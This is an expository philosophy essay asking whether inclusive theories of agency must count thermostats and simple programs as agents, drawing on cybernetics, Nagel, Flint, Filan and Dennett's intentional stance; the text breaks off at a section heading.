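# Inclusive theories of agency and whether they count thermostats and simple software as agents

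## Agents, goals and the thermostat as a test case

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Both terms depend on a distinction between what merely happens and what someone or something does. A dog chases a ball and a hummingbird drinks from a flower, but a nosebleed just happens to the person who has it. The distinction is hard to define, although most people can sort such cases easily. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero (2022) argues that defining agency as the capacity to make things happen is too broad, since the sun makes sunburn happen and vinegar makes milk curdle.

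Inclusive theories of agency deliberately require little of an agent. They count a system as an agent if it pursues a goal or regulates itself, even without thought, language or reasons. The usual objection is that thermostats and many trivial computer programs also pursue goals in some sense, so they would count as agents too. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what a given theory requires and on whether one is willing to accept a thermostat as an agent.

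### The standard conception of agency

Much of the appeal of inclusive theories comes from problems with their main rival, the standard conception of agency. On that conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which usually means acting for reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave this view its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* divides it into two claims.

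One claim is that intentional action is basic and all other action derives from it. If a woman unknowingly alerts a burglar by turning on a light, alerting him counts as something she did only because she turned on the light intentionally. The other claim is that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson held that the two were the same, and that a reason took the form of a short piece of reasoning, with a goal (light in the hall), a belief about how to reach it (this switch works the light), and an action that makes sense given both.

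Davidson also argued that a movement is an intentional action when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. Philosophers call this causal theory the standard theory. Some philosophers accept the standard conception without accepting the standard theory.

All of this fits adult humans well, but it is harder to apply to babies and animals. Davidson held that only humans have the required beliefs and desires, because having them requires competence in a language. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) reconstructs the older consensus as the view that action requires reason and reason requires language. Taken strictly, this view implies that a baby who reaches for a rattle is not acting, and neither is a dog that digs up a bone. Some philosophers have accepted this for animals. Ferrero's reading list on animal agency in *The Routledge Handbook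 of Philosophy of Agency* includes Ralf Stoecker's "Why animals can't act" (2009), along with work by Harry Frankfurt and Helen Steward on the opposite side. Frankfurt argued that a whole creature, and not just some mechanism inside it, can guide its movements, and that this is true well beyond humans.

A bacterium that swims towards food has no language and, as far as anyone can tell, no beliefs. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that it is still an agent, of a minimal kind whose goal is its own continued existence. If they are right, the standard conception under-attributes agency, excluding things that are agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, traces this problem to the conception's starting point, since an account built around human intentional action has little positive to offer about simpler forms of agency.

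There are ways to soften the conflict. Ferrero notes that "intentional" can be read weakly, to mean roughly "purposive", which applies to many animals, or strongly, to require planning, self-knowledge and a willingness to give reasons. Another option, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to treat the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency and allow more basic kinds. That seems sensible, but it leaves open how basic an agent can be, and anyone who counts a bacterium as an agent has to explain why a thermostat isn't one.

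### How a room thermostat works

The thermostat in these discussions is usually the simple on/off kind. It has a sensor that measures the room's temperature, a set temperature that the householder chooses, and a switch that turns a heater on or off. In many older models, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms or cools.

A rule that switched the heater at exactly the set temperature would work badly. According to IEEE's *Bang-bang Control* (bang-bang is the engineers' name for on/off control), such a controller would switch at extremely high frequency and wear out its relays. Designers therefore leave a gap around the set temperature, the switching band. *Relay Control*, a set of university course notes, gives the rule exactly. Let T be the measured temperature, S the set temperature and d the distance from S to either edge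 of the band:

- if T is at or below S − d, turn the heater on;
- if T is at or above S + d, turn the heater off;
- if T lies between the two, leave the heater as it was.

In the notes, d is 0.5 to 1°F for home heating. Siemens specifies a similar switching differential of 0.5 K, about 0.9°F, for one of its room thermostats.

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a house to which the rule can be applied. It is 50°F outside, and the thermostat holds the room near 55°F overnight. At 6 a.m. the setting jumps to 65°F. If d is 0.5°F, the furnace comes on because the room is far below 64.5°F, and it supplies heat faster than the house loses it. The furnace keeps running as the temperature passes 64.5°F and then 65°F, because the thermostat does not switch it on or off inside the band. It goes off at 65.5°F. The room then cools slowly towards the outside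 temperature, since the house is well insulated, and the furnace starts again at 64.5°F. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster and the furnace runs for more of the time, but the temperature still hovers around 65°F, provided the furnace is powerful enough to keep up with the heat loss.

The wall unit combines a sensor, which measures the temperature, with a controller, which compares it with the set temperature. Engineers call the furnace the actuator, because it acts to change the temperature, and they call the heat leaking out through the walls the disturbance. The gap between the measured and set temperatures drives a correction that shrinks the gap, a process known as negative feedback.

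Two details of how the thermostat works matter for the philosophical question. First, the loop regulates the temperature only at the sensor. In the textbook's example, a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire is set to 68°F, while somebody in the study freezes. So it is not obvious that "keep the house at 68°F" is the right description of the thermostat's goal, if it has one. Second, the rule needs a small memory. At 65°F the heater may be on or off, depending on which edge of the band the room last reached. It is therefore slightly wrong to describe a thermostat with a switching band as reacting only to the present temperature, as people often do.

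The set temperature comes from outside the thermostat. A householder picked 65°F, and a designer built the device to act on that setting. A derived goal is one that a system has only because a designer, an owner or a selection process gave it. Some theorists think derived goals do not count toward agency.

### Seven test cases

One example cannot show whether a criterion of agency is any good. It is easy to write a condition that excludes thermostats and also excludes babies. Seven systems, from the plainly passive to the plainly active, make a more useful test:

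- A falling stone reaches the ground along a path that Newton's laws predict.
- A pocket calculator turns keystrokes into sums by fixed rules and keeps nothing around it steady.
- A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by the rule above.
- A chess program picks moves that tend to win, in a world that consists of 64 squares.
- A policy trained by reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing outputs from inputs, which a training process has shaped by rewarding some results over others; the policy is frozen once the rule no longer changes.
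- A bacterium swims towards food and stays alive by feeding.
- An adult human can usually tell you what she is doing and why.

*Agents and Devices* (2018) takes the examples of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It adds the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays at a high level even though it responds to each position without searching ahead.

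Almost everyone agrees that the stone at one end of the list is not an agent and that the adult human at the other end is. A criterion that gets either case wrong is immediately suspect. A theory's value lies mainly in how it handles the cases in between.

Under the standard conception, only the human is clearly an agent. The stone and the calculator are not agents, and neither is the bacterium, unless someone can show that it has something like beliefs. Whether the chess program and the trained policy are agents depends on what it takes to have a mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents if ascribing beliefs and desires is right whenever it yields good predictions, which is Dennett's view. It describes the matter as far from obvious on the more common view that the system must have internal states of the right kind. Dennett's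 view may also make the thermostat an agent, because he regards it as the simplest artifact to which one can ascribe beliefs and desires. Even the standard conception therefore needs a theory of mind to exclude thermostats.

### The form of the argument

The argument against an inclusive theory has the following steps, where X is whatever the theory requires for agency, such as keeping some quantity near a set value.

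1. On the theory, X is sufficient for agency.
2. A thermostat has X.
3. A thermostat is not an agent.
4. So the theory is false.

A condition is sufficient for agency if everything that meets it is an agent. It is necessary if nothing can be an agent without meeting it. A condition is often one without being the other. For example, having four sides is necessary but not sufficient for being a square, and being a square is sufficient but not necessary for having four sides. A full definition of agency must give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

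The argument is valid. If X is sufficient for agency and the thermostat has X, then the thermostat is an agent, which contradicts step 3. One counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency, however well the theory handles other cases. A theory that fails in this way has a problem of over-attribution, meaning that it counts things as agents when they are not.

The argument does not work against a claim that X is merely necessary for agency. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose that in any genuine agent, the system's own activity must change the rules by which it transforms inputs. Some newer thermostats learn what temperature a household prefers and when people are at home, and perhaps one of these would meet the condition. That would not refute Kagan and colleagues, who say explicitly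 that their condition is not sufficient.

The argument against the standard conception has the same form, except that it challenges a necessary condition for agency instead of a sufficient one. The standard conception holds that only things that can act intentionally are agents. According to the argument, a bacterium is an agent but cannot act intentionally, so the conception is false. It also depends on a judgement about a single case, which is a little awkward for defenders of inclusive theories. If they rely on the judgement that bacteria act, they cannot dismiss the judgement that thermostats don't merely because it is an intuition.

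The premise in step 2 is often easy to support. Wong quotes the definition of artificial intelligence in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions", and a thermostat receives a temperature reading and switches a heater. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example of the simplest type of artificial agent, but it also treats calling thermostats and cells "agent-like" as broad and metaphorical.

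Step 3 has less support than its popularity suggests. Kagan and colleagues write that most people, intuitively, would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, but they cite no survey. Their reason is that a thermostat cannot evaluate alternatives or act on them "with intentionality". A defender of an inclusive theory will reply that whether agency requires intentionality is the point in dispute. The intuition is probably widespread, but this reason for it assumes the standard conception.

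### Four kinds of answer

A defender can accept the result by denying step 3 and saying that the thermostat is an agent, just a very simple one. The theory doesn't have to change. But "agent" then marks a much less interesting difference than it seemed to, and the defender needs to explain why so many people find the result absurd.

A defender can **tighten the criterion** by agreeing that thermostats are not agents and replacing X with something they lack. (Denying step 2 usually amounts to the same thing, because showing that the thermostat never had X requires a stricter definition of X.) *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum for agenthood that the thermostat fails because it only compares the current temperature with its setpoint. The paper therefore calls it a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. New conditions can concern what a system does or how it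 works inside, which Wong calls the behavioural and the architectural approach. Either kind may exclude too much. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism, which includes bacteria but excludes thermostats and every other artificial system built so far.

**Agency as a matter of degree.** Perhaps there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes "agenticness" as a spectrum, on which a thermostat can have a very small amount of agency and a human a great deal. This view would undermine steps 1 and 3, since both presuppose that a thing either is an agent or isn't. Its defenders still have to say what the scale measures and whether the stone scores zero. Ferrero also raises the possibility that the higher forms of agency are not just the lower ones with extra capacities added.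 Having reason might change the simpler capacities themselves, in which case a human and a thermostat may not belong on one scale.

**Making the verdict relative to a frame.** *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent has no answer until an observer chooses where the system's boundary runs, which variables describe it, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls these choices together a reference frame. The boundary of a thermostat, for example, might enclose the wall unit alone or include the furnace. On this view, steps 2 and 3 are incomplete, and two people who disagree about the thermostat may be using different frames. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Abel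 and colleagues call the choices arbitrary and admit that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

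## Goal-directedness as feedback and resistance to disturbance

An inclusive theory needs an account of pursuing a goal that does not mention thoughts or wants. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offered one based on negative feedback. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes as a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay became one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

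### Purpose as control by negative feedback

The authors set aside whatever is inside a system and look only at how its outputs relate to its inputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. Almost everything behaves in this sense, including a falling stone, so they sort behaviour into narrower classes:

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input or stays outside the object throughout, as with a thrown object or a soaring bird.
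- Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. Other active behaviour is random.
- Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly probably has none, because it is over before a signal could get from the eye to the muscles.
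- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object steers by where the goal is going to be. A cat runs to where the mouse is heading, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it.

On this account, a machine can serve a purpose without having one of its own. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement does not work towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it can be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have a purpose, because its own operation brings it to the target.

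Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and call the resulting definition "operationally largely meaningless". They keep the concept of purpose because they think voluntary action makes it unavoidable. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, but she doesn't choose each muscle contraction involved. They then use feedback to make the concept more precise. They reserve the word "teleological", which traditionally means "explained by an end or purpose", for behaviour controlled by the remaining gap between the current state and the goal.

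This answered a common objection to teleology, which was that it seemed to require a future event to cause an earlier one. If the present error steers the torpedo, the future collision doesn't have to cause anything. Feedback may also explain how purposeful movement breaks down. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots will get a stronger signal to turn back, may overshoot again by more, and can end up swinging more and more widely until it misses. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand similarly swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in movement.

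The essay does not discuss thermostats, but its categories apply to them. If the furnace and its fuel are part of the system, a thermostat's behaviour is active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, but not predictive, which puts it in the same class as the essay's amoeba. The wall unit alone counts as passive, since the energy it controls stays outside it.

The energy requirement also excludes a falling stone or a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl, but it seems to do so for the wrong reason. A bird soaring towards its nest is passive while it soars, yet few people would say its flight has no goal.

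### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay in 1950. Rosenblueth and Wiener list his targets in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*: the criteria for purpose, the definition of behaviour, the treatment of vagueness, the use of the word "correlation", and the claim that a system may reach a final condition. They add that he objected to almost everything in the original essay.

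Some of these complaints look justified. The essay used "correlation" for the relation between an object and its goal, and a stone that lands has reached a definite spatial relation to the ground. A clock that runs down has also reached a final condition. According to the essay, the clock does not "strive" towards any such condition, but striving is what needed a definition. Since a wound clock supplies its own energy, only the feedback requirement clearly excludes it.

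Even that requirement is awkwardly worded, because it refers to signals from the goal. A man may search his house for keys he left at work, and his search has a purpose even though he receives no signals from the keys. The thermostat raises a milder form of the same problem. At 6 a.m. there is no 65°F room to send a signal, only a 55°F room and a dial setting, which the device compares. The definition can be fixed by saying that the system compares its present state with a goal stored inside it, but then observing behaviour from outside is no longer enough to apply the definition.

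Taylor also noted that people don't have to infer their purposes from watching their own behaviour. This is awkward for the essay, which bases the concept of purpose on awareness of voluntary activity but then studies purpose entirely by observation. Rosenblueth and Wiener stood by their position. Both sides accepted that feedback exists and explains a lot, so they mostly disagreed about whether observed behaviour is enough for purpose.

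### Many routes to one result

Other philosophers tried to describe the outward pattern of goal-directed behaviour more carefully. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) concentrated on how a system's responses match changes in its environment, so that across a range of circumstances the two together lead to the same result. Ernest Nagel developed a similar view in 1961 and revised it in lectures in 1977. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out Nagel's two behavioural requirements:

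- Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points.
- Persistence means that, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal.

Nagel's example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to about 90%. Suppes (2012) writes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel denied that the knee-jerk reflex is goal-directed, even though a built-in program controls it, because it lacks persistence.

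A marble in a bowl also has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any side and returns if pushed away. A pendulum that air resistance gradually brings to rest has them too. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem because it arises for almost anything that settles into a stable state. Nagel himself wrote that if nearly every process is goal-directed, the concept no longer distinguishes anything.

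He therefore required the variables controlling the system to be independent of one another, a solution Bedau traces to Sommerhoff. Two variables are independent in this sense if, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. The marble appears to fail this requirement because, when it is 4 cm from the centre of the bowl, gravity and the slope fix the force pushing it back at that moment.

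### Does independence exclude the marble?

It depends on which variables have to be independent, and Nagel was not clear about this. Bedau goes through the options with a series of modified pendulums.

If any two variables that affect the system will do, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature qualifies as goal-directed, because temperature and gravity are independent. But it is hard to see how a rubber band could give a pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums would qualify for similar reasons.

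Requiring two independent restoring forces instead, as with the kidneys and the muscles, would not exclude a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since both gravity and magnetism act on it. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and the muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood.

A third possible reading is that the disturbing force must be independent of the restoring force. This excludes the marble and all of the pendulums, but it also excludes nearly everything Nagel wanted to include, because a regulator works by matching its restoring force to the disturbance. It would exclude the blood as well as the thermostat.

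Nagel amended the condition in 1977, partly in answer to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. The disturbing and restoring variables must be independent except for the link that the system creates. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. A thermostat also meets the condition. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the heater can be on or off when the room is at 60°F.

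Bedau replies that if the bowl's sides are broken off, the marble can be 4 cm from the old centre with nothing pushing it back, so the link between displacement and restoring force depended on how this system was built, too. A defender might answer that the governor still exists after someone unhitches it, whereas a shattered bowl has no restoring force left to vary. But a bowl made of soft metal could be bent instead, giving the slope under a marble at 4 cm any value. I find no reading of the condition that separates the bowl's shape from the thermostat's wiring.

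Another idea is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction in a goal-directed system must not be too simple. Bedau responds with the example of a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

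Suppes reports that Nagel meant independence relative to the known laws of nature, and accepted that this made the condition depend on the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had already pointed out that people before Newton regarded falling bodies as goal-directed, because they thought bodies had natural places to return to. Under that physics, the falling stone in the list of test cases would have counted as goal-directed.

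Most people probably distinguish the thermostat from the marble because the thermostat contains a part that measures the error. One has to look inside a system to find such a part, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. For small displacements, the force on the marble is roughly proportional to its distance from the centre, and an engineer could write the same equation for a controller with the bottom of the bowl as its set point.

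Bedau concludes instead that goal-directed behaviour must be good for something or someone (or, in a refinement, that someone must at least have believed or intended it to be). A marble in a bowl benefits nobody, so it is excluded. If the same marble and bowl were a creature's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although they would move exactly as before. The condition doesn't exclude the thermostat, because a warm house benefits the householder, just as the steady running of a steam engine with a governor, which Bedau counts as goal-directed, benefits its users.

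### Optimizing systems and the bottle cap

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint returns to the behavioural approach and counts the marble as an optimizing system. Flint defines such a system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. In Flint's example of a ball in a valley, the basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target is the bottom.

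Simple programs can also qualify as optimizing systems. Flint describes one that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.41421. A pocket calculator that worked this way would contain an optimizing system. The basin is smaller than Flint's description, which includes every number the computer can store. With the step size given, changing the guess to −1 leads to the negative root, and changing it to 100 produces larger and larger numbers until the calculation fails.

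A satellite does not qualify as goal-directed, because a small push moves it into a new orbit, where it stays. A frictionless pendulum doesn't qualify either, because a push leaves it swinging through a different arc, but any real pendulum qualifies because it comes to rest.

Flint acknowledges that the definition is close to a standard idea in mathematics, the attractor, which is a set of states that a system tends towards. The clause about disturbances may even be redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin just gives it a new starting point there. *Defining optimization* calls attractors "boring optimization": most definitions include them, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. (The free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist, faces a similar worry.)

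Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimizing systems and places trees only in the larger class, so it would be unfair to judge this account as a failed definition of agency. Two of Flint's other measures come closer to agency. Duality is how far the part doing the optimizing can be separated from the part it acts on. Retargetability is how far a tiny change can give the system a different target. A marble does badly on retargetability because one would have to reshape the bowl, and a tree does badly on duality. The thermostat does well on both, since it is separate from the room it heats and a slight turn of the dial changes its target from 65°F to 68°F. If these measures point towards agency, the thermostat looks more like an agent than the tree does.

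The bottle cap example comes from a dispute about a different definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. Filan objects in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a cap keeps far more water in a bottle than there would be without it, yet it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the job. He admits that one could exclude the cap because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer, so he adds a complex example, his liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, but it would be strange to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

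Flint has a good answer about the cap. The target set, in which all the water is inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin, and a water molecule outside the bottle does not tend to go back in. The answer about the liver is less direct. Flint says that the person, liver and economy together form an optimizing system, and that there doesn't have to be a fact about which part does the optimizing. That may be correct, but it leaves open which of the parts are agents, which is what people want to know when they ask which things are agents.

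The definition that Filan criticizes can also exclude too much. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he describes how to construct optimizers that don't meet it. Suppose, for example, that a thermostat holds a room at 65°F, and a backup would do the same if the first were removed. Removing the first thermostat would make no difference to the temperature, so the definition excludes it, even though it is the one controlling the temperature.

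Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that one could check whether something is an optimizer without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that he knew of no such definition. A definition of this kind would exclude the cap and perhaps the marble, but it is less clear that it would exclude the thermostat, which measures an error and acts to reduce it.

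### The thermostat and the marble with numbers

Take the textbook's house again, with 50°F outside, the thermostat set to 65°F and the same one-degree switching band. Suppose the room cools by 0.1°F an hour for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, so at 65°F it loses 1.5°F an hour. The furnace adds 6°F an hour, so the room warms by 4.5°F an hour when the furnace is on. The room takes about 13 minutes to warm across the band and 40 minutes to cool back down.

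Suppose someone then opens a window and the rate of cooling triples. At 65°F, the room now loses 4.5°F an hour with the furnace off and gains only 1.5°F an hour with it on. The thermostat still keeps the room inside the band by running the furnace for 40 minutes at a time and turning it off for 13. But if more open windows raised the rate of cooling to 0.5°F an hour per degree, the furnace could not keep the room above 62°F.

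Next, with the first window still open, someone disconnects the heater when the room is at 65°F. The switch closes at 64.5°F and stays closed, but the heater doesn't come on. The room is at about 58°F after two hours, 53°F after five and 51°F after ten. If someone warms it with a portable stove and then takes the stove away, it cools towards 50°F again.

The rim of the marble's bowl is 10 cm from the centre. If someone moves the marble 4 cm to one side and lets go, each swing carries it 70% as far from the centre as the one before, so after ten swings it is within about 1 mm of the bottom. If it is released from 8 cm on the other side, it is within about 2 mm after ten swings. If someone moves it 12 cm, it is outside the bowl and does not come back.

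| Case | Feedback, as in Rosenblueth and colleagues | Plasticity and persistence alone | Optimizing system, as in Flint | Better than without it, which Filan rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window open, heater working | Purposeful, with feedback | Directed to about 65°F | Yes, with the band as target | Yes, for closeness to 65°F |
| Heater disconnected | No, the loop is broken | Directed to 50°F | Yes, with 50°F as target | No, the wall unit makes no difference |
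| Marble moved 4 cm | No, passive | Directed to the bottom | Yes, but only weakly | Yes, the bowl keeps the marble near the centre |

Nagel's independence condition would change the second column only on some readings, and the reading that excludes the marble also excludes the working thermostat.

The disconnected heater is the most revealing case, because none of the definitions fits the ordinary description that the thermostat still has the goal of 65°F and is failing to reach it. The behavioural definitions imply that the room has acquired a new goal of 50°F, which illustrates Bedau's complaint that a broken goal-directed system would count as directed to the wrong goal. The 1943 definition avoids this, but it implies that there is no purposeful behaviour at all. The thermostat can be failing only if there is a goal that remains when the behaviour stops serving it, and the obvious candidates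 are the dial setting and the householder's intention.

### Why the thermostat always passes

Feedback separates some of the test cases. If it requires a part that measures an error and a source of energy that corrects it, this criterion excludes the falling stone and an ordinary calculator, which does nothing to correct a mistyped digit. The bacterium and the human meet the criterion. A chess program meets it in a looser sense, since it adjusts to each reply and can reach checkmate by many routes, though its distance from checkmate is harder to measure than a temperature. A frozen policy may also meet it, since the thermostat's rule is just as fixed and each new input gives the policy a chance to correct the effects of its last output. A policy that had learned to press the same lever whatever happened would not meet it, because it would never correct anything.

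Unless goal-directedness requires a measuring part, even a falling stone is hard to exclude. It reaches the ground from many heights, and a gust of wind changes only where it lands.

The thermostat satisfies every version of the definition because each version describes regulation, and engineers build thermostats to regulate temperature. The system that regulates water in the blood has more parts and copes with different disturbances, but it too corrects departures from a fixed level. A condition on regulation strict enough to exclude the thermostat is likely to exclude this system too, as one reading of Nagel does. Some philosophers are content to count thermostats as goal-directed. Tugby (2024) writes that the thermostats in his home are arguably goal-directed systems, like his snake plants and his readers.

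That is a reasonable claim about goal-directedness. It becomes an objection only when a theory adds that goal-directedness is enough for agency. One could still rank systems by how many kinds of disturbance they handle, and the thermostat would rank low, since it copes with an open window but not with a cut wire. Flint treats robustness this way, as a continuous gradient, and the definition doesn't specify where on that gradient agency would begin.

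## Predicting a system by beliefs and desires

The behavioural definitions of a goal don't allow us to say that a disconnected thermostat still has the goal of 65°F and is failing to reach it. We can say this if we describe the thermostat as wanting the room at 65°F, because a want can go unsatisfied. Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this way of talking, and his theory is why even the standard conception of agency may have to count the thermostat as an agent.

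### Three stances towards a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting a computer opponent's next move in chess.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing energy through the whole machine until it printed a move. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but hopeless in practice.

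Someone taking the design stance ignores what an object is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken, the prediction fails and one has to go back to physics. A chess player with the computer's program in front of her could work out its move by following the instructions, but Dennett wrote that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to do this.

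The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player works out the best move, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. She assumes that the machine is well designed and working properly. This method rarely identifies a single move, but it rules out most of the legal ones, since perhaps only half a dozen have any merit.

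In 1971 Dennett made only modest claims for the intentional stance. He held that a person may take it toward a computer as its opponent in a game and take the physical stance as its repairman, and that neither choice is right or wrong in itself. He thought it misplaced to worry about whether the computer "really" has beliefs. He also held that a thing is an intentional system, one that people can predict by its beliefs and desires, only in relation to the strategies of whoever is predicting it.

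### How to assign beliefs and desires

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the procedure in more detail:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

A system ought to believe, roughly, all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. For example, a man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on the next stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. The basic desires are for things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and the others are for whatever the system believes will serve these. One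 starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when it behaves less rationally than expected.

If a mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, someone who has never studied mice can predict that it will go for the cheese. They only need to assume that the mouse believes the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and that it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat.

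*True Believers* goes much further than the earlier paper, concluding that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. Dennett's examples range widely. In one, a clam keeps its shell shut because it believes there is danger about. In another, growers in places with late spring storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also reports an electrician's explanation that lightning wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another. His thermostat turns off the boiler as soon as it believes the room is warm enough.

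Dennett admits that this is a motley list that includes some metaphors and possibly some frauds. He declines to sort the real believers from the rest, because he thinks any line would be arbitrary and because the strategy works at least a little even in the worst cases.

### Does the lectern reply remove the thermostat?

If something counted as an intentional system whenever attributing beliefs and desires to it had any predictive success, everything would count. Dennett illustrates this with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose we say it believes that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so we correctly predict that the lectern won't move.

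He replies that the strategy adds no predictive power in this case. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs to fit. But with people, animals and computers, the intentional strategy is often the only practical one.

The thermostat passes this test for a householder who knows nothing about switches. From "It wants the room at 65°F", she can predict that the heater will come on during a cold night and run longer if she opens a window. An engineer learns nothing from it, because he already knows the rule that switches the heater and has to choose the thermostat's beliefs to fit that rule, much as Dennett chose the lectern's. Dennett more or less concedes this when he calls the belief talk a handy crutch for people of limited mechanical aptitude. The lectern reply therefore excludes the thermostat only for people who already know how it works.

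Dennett rejects that result because he finds it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. Humans might then not count as believers either. He borrows from Robert Nozick the idea of Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, as engineers can predict thermostats. These Martians could calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But Dennett argues that they would overlook a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

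But thermostats also show this kind of pattern. One model may use a bending metal strip and another an electronic sensor, and either can control a gas or an oil furnace, but all of them keep the room near the set temperature. The argument that humans have beliefs and desires even if Martians could predict them from physics alone therefore also applies to thermostats, which engineers can predict from their parts. Dennett more or less accepts this. He calls the thermostat a "degenerate" intentional system, but he doesn't deny that it is one.

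A better reason to exclude the lectern, which Dennett doesn't give, is that ascribing a desire to stay put leads to a false prediction when somebody pushes it. An agent that wanted above all to stay where it was would resist the push or try to get back afterwards, but the lectern slides and stays in its new place. The thermostat still behaves as predicted when an open window cools the room, because it turns on the heating. This is Nagel's persistence again, and it gives no reason to exclude the thermostat.

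Like the lectern, the falling stone fails this test, because saying that it wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what people already know about unsupported stones. The pocket calculator is harder to exclude. The feedback criterion excludes it, but anyone who treats it as knowing arithmetic and wanting to display correct answers will predict its outputs almost perfectly, over billions of possible sums. By the standard of reliable and voluminous prediction, it does better than the thermostat. One could object that this is only the design stance, because the calculator is doing what somebody built it to do, but the same objection applies to the thermostat.

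A chess program, a bacterium and a human all count as agents under the intentional stance. So does a frozen policy that plays go well, because the intentional stance doesn't require that the policy can still change.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

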